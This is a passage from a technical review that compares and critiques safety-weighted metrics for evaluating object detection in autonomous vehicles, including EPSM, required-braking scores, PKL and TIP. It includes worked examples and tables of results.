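Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, a paper they first presented in 2020, go further and grade the collision that a miss could cause. They predict how the ego vehicle and each object will move during the time the car needs to brake, plus 10%. A missed object is critical if it comes closer than the safe distance given by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published set of driving rules and formulas. They then estimate the impact speed and choose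 one of four scores:

| Likely result of the collision | Score |
|---|---|
| Almost no effect | 0.9 |
| Minor injuries | 0.75 |
| Serious injuries | 0.5 |
| Death | 0 |

Volk and colleagues multiply a measure of detection quality by the lowest score in a frame, and reduce the result further when detection is late. Their four values are judgements, with the middle two set by dividing the scale into equal steps rather than by comparing the harm.

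In one scene from KITTI, a set of recorded drives, a detector found five of nine objects and reported none that weren't there. Its precision was 100% and its recall 56%, but its safety score was 0 because one of the missed objects was a cyclist whom the car could have killed. The researchers had raised the speeds in the recording to create this collision. Because 0 is the lowest possible score, a detector that missed all nine objects would have scored the same.

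Volk and colleagues also compared three camera-based detectors on KITTI and on three simulated roads. Their results include several rank reversals:

| Test | mAP: YOLOv3 | mAP: Faster R-CNN | mAP: RRC | Safety: YOLOv3 | Safety: Faster R-CNN | Safety: RRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Motorway | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Crossing | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
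| Rural road | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

On the motorway, RRC had the lowest mAP and the highest safety score. Volk and colleagues say that it found the fewest objects overall but the most collision-relevant ones. That may be true, but the table isn't enough to confirm it, because the safety score differs from mAP in more than its collision grades. Half of the underlying quality measure is the average overlap between detected boxes and real ones, calculated only for objects that the detector found. A detector that finds few objects but outlines them accurately benefits from this, even if it isn't good at finding the dangerous ones. RRC found 4% of the objects on the motorway. On the rural road, which had only two objects, it had a recall of 14% and still got the best safety score. Separating the two explanations would require recomputing the scores without the collision grades.

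### Multiplying criticality by severity

The same group at the University of Tübingen has since published a successor. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, give each object a weight that is the product of its criticality C and the severity I of a collision with it:

W = C × I

They compare this with the way engineers combine severity and probability under ISO 26262. C stands in for probability here, though nobody has calibrated it as one. For vehicles, C is the highest of several scores, one of which comes from time-to-collision (TTC):

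C = 1 / (1 + e^(3 × (TTC − 2.5)))

This gives 0.99 at 1 second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at 4 seconds, so the score has no sharp cut-off. Other scores cover near misses and vehicles approaching from behind. A pedestrian who could walk to the car within about four seconds gets a C of 1.

Gamerdinger and colleagues estimate severity with statistical models fitted to real accidents. The pedestrian model uses the car's speed and the pedestrian's age. At 50 km/h, it gives a 40-year-old a 5% probability of death and an 80% probability of serious injury, which they convert to a severity of 0.64. For a 70-year-old, the probabilities are 20% and 91%, and the severity is 0.72. An evaluator would have to assume an age for pedestrians in most recordings, and decide whether missing an older person should count as a worse error.

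The accident data don't determine how to convert probabilities into a severity. On the EPSM scale, an even chance of serious injury has a severity of 0.4 and certain death has a severity of 1, so death counts only 2.5 times as much. Someone who thinks a death is 50 times as bad could accept the injury model and still reject the weights.

The object score for a frame gives extra influence to the worst errors:

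S_obj = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + …) / (16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)

Here w is an object's weight and c is its criticality. *EPSM* describes the weights as being in increasing order, but its stated aim of emphasising the worst case requires the largest weight to come first. Detected objects must also add nothing to the numerator for perfect detection to score 1.

Suppose a scene has three objects and the detector misses one with a severity of 0.8. The other two each have a criticality of 0.5. If the missed object's criticality is 0.9, its weight is 0.72 and the score is 1 − 11.52/16.9, or 0.32. If its criticality is only 0.1, the score is 0.69. Ordinary recall is two thirds in both cases.

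If the missed object is the only one in the scene, its criticality appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula and cancels out, leaving 1 − I. A barely critical car then lowers the score as much as one of the same severity that is about to hit the ego vehicle. Dividing by the criticality in the scene keeps the score between 0 and 1, but it also means that scores from different scenes don't measure danger on a common scale.

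The score does fall as the danger increases in the scene Gamerdinger and colleagues use as an illustration. The ego vehicle approaches a junction and fails to detect a car from the left that is about to hit it. Over 28 frames, S_obj drops from 0.74 to 0.04 as the cars converge. Meanwhile, the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector finds most other objects.

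EPSM also covers lane detection, since a car that misjudges its lane may steer into an object that would otherwise be harmless. It combines the two scores with a power mean:

S = 1 − [((1 − S_obj)⁵ + (1 − S_lane)⁵) / 2]^(1/5)

The fifth power makes the worse score dominate. With an object score of 0.04 and a perfect lane score of 1, the result is 0.16, compared with 0.52 for an ordinary average. A final step lowers the result if the car places itself in the wrong lane and also misses an object in that lane. If the car places itself in the correct lane and the missed object is in the adjacent lane, the step raises the result slightly, presumably to offset some of the earlier deduction.

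The larger test covers 159 simulated crashes from the DeepAccident dataset. Mean recall was 0.95, but S_obj averaged 0.70 and fell as low as 0.02. Gamerdinger and colleagues generated the detections with a statistical sensor model to control the errors. The test therefore shows that the score responds to dangerous misses, but not whether using it would change which detector a team chooses.

The scores' verbal ratings need the same caution. Volk and colleagues call a score between 0.4 and 0.6 "good", while EPSM calls the same range "bad".

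### Testing the measures of criticality

All these scores depend on which objects count as critical, so Gamerdinger and colleagues compared the available measures in 2025. Using the same 159 crashes, they checked how often each measure flagged the car that went on to hit the ego vehicle. In 2026 they tested several of the measures again on about 5.5 million labelled objects, most of them not critical. The table combines the two studies.

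| Measure | Share of frames in which it flagged the colliding car (2025) | Precision, all objects (2026) | Recall, all objects (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision | 17% to 35% | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| RSS | 17% to 19% | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Time-to-accident | 98% | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| SACRED | 98% | 0.08 | 0.80 |

Time-to-accident is meant to give the time left before a crash when a road user starts to evade, and SACRED is a set of safe distances for motorways. Both did very well in the 2025 comparison by Gamerdinger and colleagues, and a combination of the two flagged the colliding car in every frame. But the researchers didn't count false alarms, so a rule that called every object critical would also have scored perfectly.

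The 2026 study by Gamerdinger and colleagues revealed this problem. Time-to-accident had a precision of 0.08, so about 12 of every 13 objects it flagged were not critical according to the labels. An evaluator who relied on the 2025 results could have picked a measure that gives almost every object a high weight, which is close to counting all errors equally.

The 2026 study also introduced a measure for pedestrians and cyclists. It classes a pedestrian as critical if the area they could reach at a fast walk of 2.8 metres per second overlaps the area the car could reach. The pedestrian's area extends in every direction but is shifted slightly forward. Any pedestrian on the road ahead within twice the car's braking distance also counts as critical. On pedestrians, the measure had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.45, against 0.61 and 0.28 for RSS. The researchers report an F1 score of 0.57,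 although that precision and recall would give 0.61. Either figure is well above the 0.39 for RSS, but the measure still misses more than half of the pedestrians labelled critical.

A random forest, a common machine-learning method, reached an F1 score of 0.94 across all types of road user, but it mainly had to learn to imitate the researchers' labelling rules. They generated the labels by formula from positions, speeds and other vehicle data, and gave the model much of the same information. They also chose its decision threshold on the test data, which favours a higher score. The pedestrian measure has a similar advantage, because one of the two labelling methods also uses reachable areas. The comparison includes no independent judgement of which objects were dangerous.

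### From distance and speed to required braking

Kaul and colleagues replace the abstract weight with a physical quantity, how hard the ego vehicle would have to brake because of an error. Calculating it requires only the distance R to the object, the closing speed Δv and the reaction delay t.

During the delay, the car closes in by Δv × t, so the remaining distance is R − Δv × t. If it then brakes at a constant rate a, it takes Δv/a seconds to match the object's speed. The closing speed falls evenly from Δv to zero, averaging Δv/2, so the car closes in by another Δv²/(2a). Braking is just hard enough if this uses up the remaining distance:

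Δv² / (2a) = R − Δv × t

a = Δv² / (2 × (R − Δv × t))

Suppose a detector reports a stationary phantom 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres per second, and the delay is 0.3 seconds. The car covers 3 metres before it starts to brake and has 17 metres left:

a = 100 / (2 × 17) ≈ 2.9 m/s²

From 10 metres, the car would need to brake at 7.1 m/s². If the phantom seemed to be moving away at 5 m/s, the car would need only 0.7 m/s² from 20 metres, because halving the closing speed divides the numerator by four.

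*Criticality Metrics* (Westhofen, 2026), a catalogue of such measures, gives a scale for interpreting these rates. On this scale, braking between 2 and 4 m/s² is a "considerable reaction", and braking at 6 m/s² or more is emergency braking. Kaul and colleagues call a missed object critical if it would require braking at 4 m/s² or more.

The result depends on how the evaluator measures distance. Kaul and colleagues use the distance to the object's centre. If the 20 metres in the example separate the centres of two cars, each 4.5 metres long, the gap between their bumpers is 15.5 metres. The required braking is then 4.0 m/s² instead of 2.9, which would move a missed car from moderate to critical.

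### Scores for braking and steering

A phantom and a missed object at the same distance produce the same value of a, but the phantom makes the car slow down unnecessarily, while the missed object forces it to brake late. Kaul and colleagues therefore define separate scores for the two errors. They track each error over successive frames and give each track one value.

**False Speed Reduction (FSR)** is how long a phantom lasts multiplied by the average braking it would demand, which gives a speed. In one example, a phantom lasted 12 seconds and demanded 1.46 m/s², for an FSR of 17.5 m/s. Another lasted 1.5 seconds and demanded about 6.4 m/s², for an FSR of 9.5 m/s. By FSR, the long, mild error is nearly twice as bad. Under the 3.5 m/s² limit in Topan and colleagues' example, only the short one would matter, because sudden stops surprise the driver behind. Neither study has accident data to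 show which view is right.

**Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR)** is the highest braking rate required at any moment while the detector misses an object, capped at 10 m/s². It also accounts for the object's own acceleration. If a car 20 metres ahead is travelling at the ego vehicle's speed but braking at 3 m/s², the simple formula gives 0 because the closing speed is still zero, while the fuller equations give about 3 m/s². The fuller equations are an improvement, but they treat the car ahead as still decelerating after it should have stopped. If both cars start at 10 m/s and the car ahead stays still once it stops, the ego vehicle needs to brake at only about 1.5 m/s².

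**Lateral Evasion Acceleration (LEA)** measures how sharply the car would have to steer instead. Two cars 1.8 metres wide need 2.3 metres between their centres to pass with half a metre to spare. If the car has T seconds to move sideways by a distance y, it needs a sideways acceleration of 2y/T². For a stationary object directly ahead, y is 2.3 metres. If the object is 20 metres away and the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, the car would reach it in 2 seconds. That leaves 1.7 seconds after the delay, so the car needs a sideways acceleration of 1.6 m/s².

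Kaul and colleagues, however, use an earlier collision time. They surround each vehicle with an ellipse that grows to cover the places it could reach by accelerating, braking or swerving moderately, and they count a collision as soon as two ellipses overlap. For the same object, this happens after 1.2 seconds, which cuts the time left for steering to 0.9 seconds and raises the required acceleration to 5.7 m/s², above their cap of 5 m/s². Their method of predicting the collision is the only reason a gentle swerve becomes one at the limit they allow.

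### How three detection systems compared

Kaul and colleagues tested three systems on nuScenes and on Argoverse 2, another set of recorded drives. AB3DMOT and CenterPoint use only lidar, while BEVFusion combines lidar and cameras. The table gives the results for cars.

| | AB3DMOT | CenterPoint | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes: phantom tracks | 36,239 | 40,172 | 3,440 |
| nuScenes: total FSR (m/s) | 60,242 | 39,955 | 4,723 |
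| nuScenes: missed tracks | 3,252 | 3,554 | 3,865 |
| nuScenes: total MDR (m/s²) | 7,550 | 8,247 | 9,766 |
| Argoverse 2: phantom tracks | 56,614 | 108,054 | 7,490 |
| Argoverse 2: total FSR (m/s) | 5,315 | 12,025 | 1,780 |
| Argoverse 2: missed tracks | 9,074 | 8,162 | 8,617 |
| Argoverse 2: total MDR (m/s²) | 21,214 | 16,419 | 19,261 |

On nuScenes, CenterPoint had more phantoms than AB3DMOT but a third less accumulated braking. Kaul and colleagues attribute the difference to AB3DMOT's phantoms lasting longer. On Argoverse 2, CenterPoint had more than twice as much accumulated braking as AB3DMOT, so a team comparing the two systems by this measure would choose a different one on each dataset.

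That comparison on nuScenes is also the only one of the eight in which weighting changed the order of the three systems. The weighted totals rank them in the same order as plain counts do for trucks on both datasets, for missed cars on both datasets, and for phantom cars on Argoverse 2.

The weights matter more for the trade-off between phantoms and misses. On nuScenes, BEVFusion had 32,799 fewer phantom cars than AB3DMOT but missed 613 more real ones. If all phantoms count equally and all misses count equally, the break-even weight is about 54, so AB3DMOT is the better choice only if a miss is more than 54 times as bad as a phantom. By the effort totals, BEVFusion saves 55,519 m/s of needless braking and adds 2,216 m/s² of late braking, so the break-even weight is 25. Kaul and colleagues don't propose how to weight misses against phantoms, so a team would have to choose its own weight.

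All three systems also ran with a confidence threshold of 0.1, which lets through many doubtful detections. The researchers acknowledge that this threshold gives each system a different balance between precision and recall. By Elkan's argument about unequal costs, each system should have a threshold that suits the costs before the systems are compared, and AB3DMOT might lose many of its phantoms that way.

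Kaul and colleagues report that 65% to 93% of errors fell below their criticality thresholds, which were 4 m/s² for misses and 2.5 m/s for phantoms. Most errors in a plain count would therefore have required little response from the car. The share was even higher for phantom cars on Argoverse 2, where only 312 of AB3DMOT's 56,614 tracks (fewer than 1%) were critical. These shares depend on the chosen thresholds and on which errors pass the collision test.

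### Misses off the car's path and impossible speeds

An error gets a score only if its growing ellipse overlaps the ego vehicle's within five seconds. The ellipses don't account for lanes, kerbs or barriers. Each one grows sideways with an acceleration of 2 m/s², which adds 25 metres after five seconds, so two cars driving side by side 50 metres apart count as a possible collision. In Topan and colleagues' terms, this test is nearly complete but far from sound.

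It let through 98% of the missed tracks and 93% of the phantom tracks on nuScenes. Among missed cars with a critical MDR, about 90% never came within 1.75 metres of the ego vehicle's path, and the median distance to the side was more than 20 metres. Many of these were probably oncoming cars or traffic on other roads. They got high scores because MDR measures only the braking needed along the direction of travel, as if the object were straight ahead.

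Using the same gate for every system doesn't make the irrelevant errors cancel out, though Kaul and colleagues argue that it keeps comparisons between systems informative. If the 90% applies equally to AB3DMOT, only about 70 of its 696 critical missed cars would have been near the car's path, and the other 626 could decide the ranking.

The researchers also tried a stricter gate, which predicts a single path for each vehicle and checks whether the two outlines overlap. Critical misses fell from 2,946 to 47, and critical phantoms from 12,562 to 99. The stricter gate can leave out collisions that would happen only if someone changed course, so 47 may be too low. Still, changing the gate reduced critical misses by a factor of more than 60, far more than any difference between the three systems.

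It also affects the claim that MDR finds dangers that other measures miss. Of the 3,237 missed tracks with an MDR above 3 m/s², 42% never had a time-to-collision below 2 seconds. Kaul and colleagues take this as evidence that MDR adds information. But if most of the high scores belong to objects well off the car's path, many of these tracks may have been harmless, as their time-to-collision suggested. With the stricter gate, the rank correlation between MDR and the simple braking formula rose from 0.30 to 0.68.

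FSR has a different problem, which is that it can exceed the speed a car has to lose. The highest value for a single phantom car was 200 metres per second, or 720 km/h. The recorded car didn't react to the phantom, so it kept its speed, and the calculation counts the same braking again in every frame. A car that reacted would slow down and need less braking in later frames.

The value of 200 is the cap of 10 m/s² multiplied by the 20-second length of a nuScenes scene. A phantom can reach it without requiring full braking throughout, because Kaul and colleagues average the braking only over frames in which the phantom requires some, then multiply by the whole time it persists. A 20-second phantom that requires 10 m/s² in a single half-second frame and nothing in the others therefore gets an FSR of 200. Multiplying each frame's braking by its duration and adding the results would give 5.

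FSR thus has units of speed but doesn't measure the speed a car would lose. The distortion is greatest for long-lasting phantoms, which put AB3DMOT behind CenterPoint on nuScenes. Capping each phantom's total at the car's actual speed would remove the impossible values and might also remove the only rank reversal.

MDR can also understate the braking an error would demand, because the driver in the recording saw the objects that the detector missed. In one example from Argoverse 2, BEVFusion missed a car directly ahead for about 16 seconds, but the MDR was only 2.4 m/s². Both cars slowed to a stop during that time, so the closing speed fell to zero. A car that relied on BEVFusion would have had no reason to slow down with the traffic, and might have needed to brake much harder once it detected the car ahead.

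## Letting the driving planner decide which errors matter

A formula for required braking leaves out where the car is going. Missing a car in the left lane matters more if the ego vehicle is about to move left than if it is about to turn right. The planner has this information, because it turns the detected objects into a path and speed. An evaluator can therefore run a planner twice, first on the real objects and then on the detected ones, and score the detector by how much the output changes. Errors that don't change the output don't affect the score, and nobody has to choose limits for distance or time.

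### How PKL compares two plans

Planning KL-divergence (PKL), which Ceccarelli and Montecchi used to test their criticality filter, works this way. Philion and colleagues first trained a neural network as a planner on nuScenes. Its input is a bird's-eye map that extends 17 metres behind the car, 60 metres ahead and 38.5 metres to each side, divided into 30-centimetre square cells. The map marks pedestrian crossings, walkways, car parks and the objects around the car at five moments over the past two seconds. The network estimates the probability that the car will be in each cell at every quarter of a second over the next four seconds. It learned to do this from 1.2 million recorded trajectories. Most belonged to other cars in the scenes, and including them made its predictions more accurate.

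To score a detector at a given moment, the evaluator takes three steps:

1. Run the planner on the annotated objects, which gives a distribution of future positions P.
2. Run it on the detector's output, which gives a distribution Q.
3. Calculate how far Q diverges from P at each future time, and add up the results.

The third step uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

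D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

For each position x, the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities and weights it by P(x). If the two distributions are the same, every ratio is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the divergence is 0.

Suppose only two outcomes are possible, driving on and stopping. Given the real objects, the planner gives driving on a probability of 0.9. The table shows the divergence for different detector outputs.

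| Probability of driving on, from the detected objects | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 |
| 0.001 | 5.89 |

In the last row, a phantom has made the planner almost certain to stop on an open road. The opposite error is a miss that makes the car drive on when it should stop. If the probability of driving on should be 0.001 and the miss raises it to 0.9, the divergence is 2.29, so the needless stop scores more than twice as badly as the failure to stop. The formula depends on the planner's probabilities and has no term for what happens to anyone on the road.

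PKL also depends on how well the planner predicts driving. On recordings it had not been trained on, the position it predicted as most likely was on average 1.27 metres from the car's real one. Philion and colleagues claim only that the planner is good enough to reflect which detections matter. They also assume that other road users don't react to the ego vehicle during the four seconds.

The planner imitates recorded drivers, and its map has no layer for lane boundaries or traffic lights. It may therefore use other cars as clues, for example treating a stationary queue as a sign of a red light. Missing a car in that queue could change the planner's prediction even if the ego vehicle would never have hit that car.

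### Finding the objects a planner reacts to

The same calculation can produce a consequence weight for a single object. Philion and colleagues deleted one annotated object at a time and calculated the PKL to measure how much each one influenced the plan. The most influential objects were not always the nearest. In the test where they deleted five vehicles per scene and NDS hardly changed, PKL was worse when the missing vehicles were closer or faster.

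Philion and colleagues also placed phantoms one metre square at many points around the car. The most harmful positions were mostly on the car's most likely path. In the worst moment for MEGVII, then a leading detector, a phantom just in front of the car made the lorry ahead seem to be reversing, so the planner predicted that the car would stop. MEGVII's best moment included several phantom pedestrians, but they made no difference because the car was waiting at a traffic light. The researchers add that a robotaxi needs to detect people on the pavement accurately, so these phantoms could matter for another task.

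*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses, while the car is driving, which parts of a camera image to examine at high resolution. The system first detects objects at low resolution and tests where a hypothetical extra object would change the car's action. It then examines those areas, along with the detected objects that justify the current action. On three datasets, it chose the same action as full high-resolution detection in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, using 22% to 27% of the pixels.

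With the braking controller, an error's weight can depend strongly on what the car is currently doing. If the car is already braking as hard as it can, detecting another object can't make it brake harder, so missing an object has a weight of zero at that moment, even if the object is directly ahead.

### What people thought of PKL's choices

To check PKL against human judgement, Philion and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, two sets of detections for the same two-second scene and asked them which was more dangerous. Across 75 scenes and 730 responses, the workers agreed with PKL 79% of the time and with NDS 21%.

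A 79% majority would be unlikely to arise by chance from an even split, even if the 730 responses held no more information than 75 independent ones. But the researchers picked only cases in which PKL and NDS disagreed, so the study doesn't show how often choosing PKL over NDS would matter.

The errors were also artificial. The researchers shifted, turned and resized the annotated boxes slightly, deleted 5% of them and added one phantom per frame. Real detectors make different errors, and often repeat them from frame to frame. NDS was also at a disadvantage because it is a score for a whole dataset, and the researchers had to approximate it for two-second clips.

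Some workers seem to have misunderstood the task. One commented that the car "runs into an object". Philion and colleagues concluded that the survey had not made clear to everyone what a phantom or a miss was. Even the workers who understood were judging how dangerous an error looked, and there was no accident data to check their judgments against.

### Re-scoring the nuScenes entries

In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) calculated PKL for every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. The group included two of PKL's creators. PKL needs a fixed list of objects, so for each class they set each detector's confidence threshold to the value that maximized its F1 score.

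The PKL and mAP rankings closely matched, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean identical rankings). Among the competitive entries (mAP above 0.45), the correlation was only 0.47. As with the Object Criticality Model, the choice of score mattered mainly between detectors of similar quality. Some of the drop is expected, since good detectors are harder to rank than a mix of good and useless ones. The correlation can't show which ranking is better for driving.

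The confidence threshold can also change the ranking. The table gives the median PKL of two lidar detectors at different thresholds for cars, where lower is better.

| Threshold for cars | MEGVII | Noah |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.35 | 2.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 3.60 |

Noah's best result is better than MEGVII's, but MEGVII does better at thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Elkan's advice to set each model's threshold before comparing models therefore applies here too.

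PKL also reflects how difficult the driving is. At night, Noah's mAP fell from 0.65 to 0.39, yet its median PKL improved from 0.65 to 0.25. The camera detector MonoDIS found very little in the dark, with an mAP of 0.08, but its PKL was still better than its average over all scenes. Guo and colleagues suggest that planning is easier at night because there are fewer objects, especially pedestrians. A team that compared PKL between night-time and daytime datasets could wrongly conclude that its detector works better in the dark.

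More errors don't always raise PKL. When Guo and colleagues put a ring of phantom cars 3 metres from the ego vehicle, PKL was 217 for ten cars and 179 for thirty. They suggest that the planner searches for a path through moderate congestion but plans to stay still when surrounded.

### When PKL and criticality weights disagree

Rønnestad and colleagues compared PKL with the Object Criticality Model, which two of the three researchers had created. They ran the SSN detector on randomly selected moments from nuScenes and counted only cars. They combined criticality-weighted precision and recall into one weighted F1 score. They then deleted detected cars or added phantom ones near the ego vehicle.

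| Detector output | Rank correlation, all samples | Rank correlation, at most four cars |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| With added misses | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| With added phantoms | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The two scores agree most closely on misses in simple scenes. PKL generally responds more to added phantoms, and the criticality score to added misses. PKL combines both kinds of error into one number, whereas the Object Criticality Model reports them separately. Rønnestad and colleagues recommend using the two together.

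In one scene, the ego vehicle was turning right at a junction while two cars crossed in front of it. A PointPillars detector reported two phantom objects almost directly ahead, which gave it a weighted F1 of 0.69, against 0.96 for SSN. PKL, for which lower is better, ranked PointPillars ahead, with 0.68 against 3.67 for SSN. Adding another phantom object raised the PKL for PointPillars to 20.74, which put SSN ahead.

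They then deleted the car nearest to the ego vehicle from SSN's output. PKL improved slightly, from 3.67 to 3.31, even though the output now lacked one of the two most important cars in the scene. The deletion had moved the predicted positions closer to those based on the annotations, presumably because it partly offset other errors. An error's weight under PKL therefore depends on the detector's other errors at the same moment.

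### From a changed path to a changed utility

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, object that the size of a change in the path doesn't determine how much harm it does. Detecting a traffic cone that isn't there may send the car on a long detour, which only wastes time. Misjudging a real cone's position slightly may shift the path by less than a metre, yet make the car hit the cone. If the car can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, switching sides changes the path a great deal but does no harm.

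The TIP score, named after the paper, uses the values the planner assigns to its options. Many planners assign a utility to each possible action in each possible situation, with large negative values for collisions and smaller ones for harsh braking or delay. They then choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is its average utility across the possible situations, weighted by their probabilities. The planner's preference for one action over another is the difference between their expected utilities.

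TIP starts with the best action given the real objects. For each alternative, it calculates how much the planner's preference for the best action over that alternative changes when the planner gets the detected objects instead. The score is the largest drop, written as a negative number, or 0 if no preference drops.

In Li and Yang's example, a car 2 metres wide drives along the middle of a road 6 metres wide. A cone stands near the left edge, but the detector places it in the car's path. Hitting the cone has a utility of −10, and braking hard has a utility of −5 wherever the cone is.

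| | Real cone | Detected cone |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the left of the road's centre | 2 to 3 m | 0 to 1 m |
| Utility of driving on | 0 | −10 |
| Utility of braking hard | −5 | −5 |
| Preference for driving on | +5 | −5 |

The preference falls from +5 to −5, so the car brakes for no reason and the TIP score is −10. The detector was wrong by 2 metres. A 5-metre error that placed the cone near the right edge would have left the utilities unchanged, and the score would be 0. Li and Yang call the part of an error that changes the comparison between actions planning-critical, and the rest planning-invariant.

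An error can also strengthen the case for the right choice. Suppose the cone could be anywhere within 1.5 metres of the centre. If the car drives on, it has a two-in-three chance of hitting the cone and an expected utility of −6.7, so braking is better by 1.7. If the detector wrongly reports that the cone is certainly within half a metre of the centre, that margin grows to 5. The car still correctly brakes, but with too much confidence, and TIP does not penalise the error.

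### What TIP leaves out of the cost

TIP comes closer to measuring consequences than PKL does, but it measures how far an error shifts the difference in utility between actions, rather than how much utility the car loses through the action it takes. Suppose the obstacle is a pedestrian and a collision has a utility of −1,000. A phantom pedestrian reduces the preference for driving on from +5 to −995, for a score of −1,000, but the car only brakes needlessly and loses 5. If the detector misses a real pedestrian, the preference for braking falls from +995 to −5, which also gives −1,000, but the car hits someone, which is 995 worse than braking.

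In this example, the two errors get the same score no matter how bad the collision is. Scoring the chosen action against the real scene would give them different scores.

TIP can also penalise errors that leave the car's behaviour unchanged. In one of Li and Yang's artificial scenes, phantom vehicles on both sides of the car left its planned path almost the same, with a PKL of 0.25, but the TIP score was −61.7 because that path passed very close to them. The error was harmless in its realised consequences, but a team that wants to measure potential consequences might accept the penalty, since the next such phantom could appear somewhere more dangerous.

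In slow traffic, PKL can miss a serious change in the plan. A phantom close ahead of a car that was already braking gently gave a PKL of only 0.8, because a slow car can't move far with or without the phantom. But the planned braking became so abrupt that its jerk, or rate of change of acceleration, went from −0.7 to −76.4 m/s³, when the usual limit is about −1. TIP scored this error at −115.

### The miss at 30 metres

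Li and Yang also used TIP to test the assumption that missing a closer object is always worse. In their test, a car travels at 14 m/s towards a stationary obstacle that its detector has missed. The planner limits braking to 4 m/s² for comfort, so the car needs about 30 metres to stop.

PKL and SDE-APD, a score that weights errors by one over the cube of their distance, both get worse the closer the missed obstacle is. TIP is worst at 30 metres, where the car could just have stopped if it had detected the obstacle. At 20 or 25 metres it would have hit the obstacle anyway. Another car, which can brake at 6 m/s², needs only about 20 metres to stop, so detecting the obstacle at 25 metres would prevent the crash.

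The logic is sound if all that matters is whether a collision happens, but braking also makes an unavoidable collision less severe. At 4 m/s², braking from 14 metres per second takes 24.5 metres, so about 5.5 of the 30 metres must account for delays and the length of the vehicles. If the obstacle is 20 metres away, the car can brake over the remaining 14.5 metres and hit it at 9 metres per second instead of 14, with about 40% of the energy. A pedestrian hit at the lower speed could be injured rather than killed.

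Whether TIP captures this benefit depends on the utility function. Li and Yang describe four groups of terms, which cover smooth motion, distance from obstacles, traffic rules and progress towards the destination. They don't list impact speed or injury.

### Choosing a checkpoint or a detector

Li and Yang, who work at the self-driving company QCraft, also used the scores to choose between versions of a lidar detector. They trained it for 15 epochs, or passes through the training data, and saved a checkpoint after each. They then scored the checkpoints on 1,000 recorded scenarios using QCraft's own planner.

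NDS generally kept rising during training, so the last checkpoints scored best. Li and Yang say this is because NDS combines the same kinds of error that training reduces. PKL and TIP improved little after the seventh epoch, and both were best at checkpoints from the middle of training. Li and Yang suggest that stopping early may even make the car drive better. However, they compared checkpoints from only one training run and did not drive a car with an early and a late checkpoint to compare them.

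They also compared this detector, Pillar, with two versions of a newer one. PillarNeXt-1F uses a single lidar frame and PillarNeXt-5F uses five. Li and Yang reverse the sign of PKL, so higher is better in every row.

| Score | Pillar | PillarNeXt-1F | PillarNeXt-5F |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.730 | 0.693 | 0.744 |
| SDE-APD | 0.843 | 0.852 | 0.878 |
| PKL | −8.1 | −9.2 | −7.9 |
| TIP | −10.5 | −11.7 | −9.1 |

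PillarNeXt-1F ranks above Pillar on SDE-APD but below it on the other three scores. Li and Yang explain that one frame isn't enough to estimate speed accurately, and SDE-APD doesn't count speed errors. A team that adopted SDE-APD's distance weights to make its test more realistic would have picked the detector that does worse on both planner-based scores, while a team using NDS, which has no weights for danger, would have picked the better one.

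The team would choose PillarNeXt-5F on any of the four scores, so the disagreement matters only if that version is too slow or unavailable. Li and Yang give no confidence intervals, and PillarNeXt-5F leads Pillar by just 0.2 on PKL.

Li and Yang collected 258 pairs of scenarios in which TIP disagreed with another score about which detection error was worse. Ten drivers sided with TIP over NDS 82% of the time, over SDE-APD 66% and over PKL 61%. This study used real detection errors, which makes it more relevant than the one with Mechanical Turk workers. But 61% to 39% is a modest lead, and Li and Yang don't say how many pairs each comparison used. If a third of them compared TIP with PKL, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, almost enough to include an even split.

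### The same error under a different planner

PKL and TIP both measure a detector together with a planner. In *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, Ivanovic and Pavone (2021) point out that if PKL gets worse, the evaluator can't easily tell whether the detector or the planner is at fault, since a better planner might have handled the same errors. They add that neural planners like PKL's are much less common in real vehicles than other kinds.

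The same detection error can matter with one planner and not with another. Missing a car behind the ego vehicle has no effect on TIP with QCraft's planner, because that planner never reverses. When Li and Yang calculated TIP with PKL's neural planner, which may reverse, objects behind the ego vehicle sometimes mattered.

Ivanovic and Pavone propose using a cost function instead of a complete planner. They fit a simple function to recorded human driving, with terms such as progress, effort and closeness to other road users. The weight of an error depends on the function's gradient, which is how quickly the cost changes as the other road user's position changes. In a simulated head-on encounter, two predictions of the other vehicle's movement were equally inaccurate, but the first veered into the ego vehicle's path and the second veered away. The gradient was 0.90 for the first prediction,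 0.21 for the second and 0.57 for the vehicle's true movement. The method adds weight only when a prediction's gradient is higher than the true one, so the first error gets a weight of 1.33 and the second gets a weight of 1.

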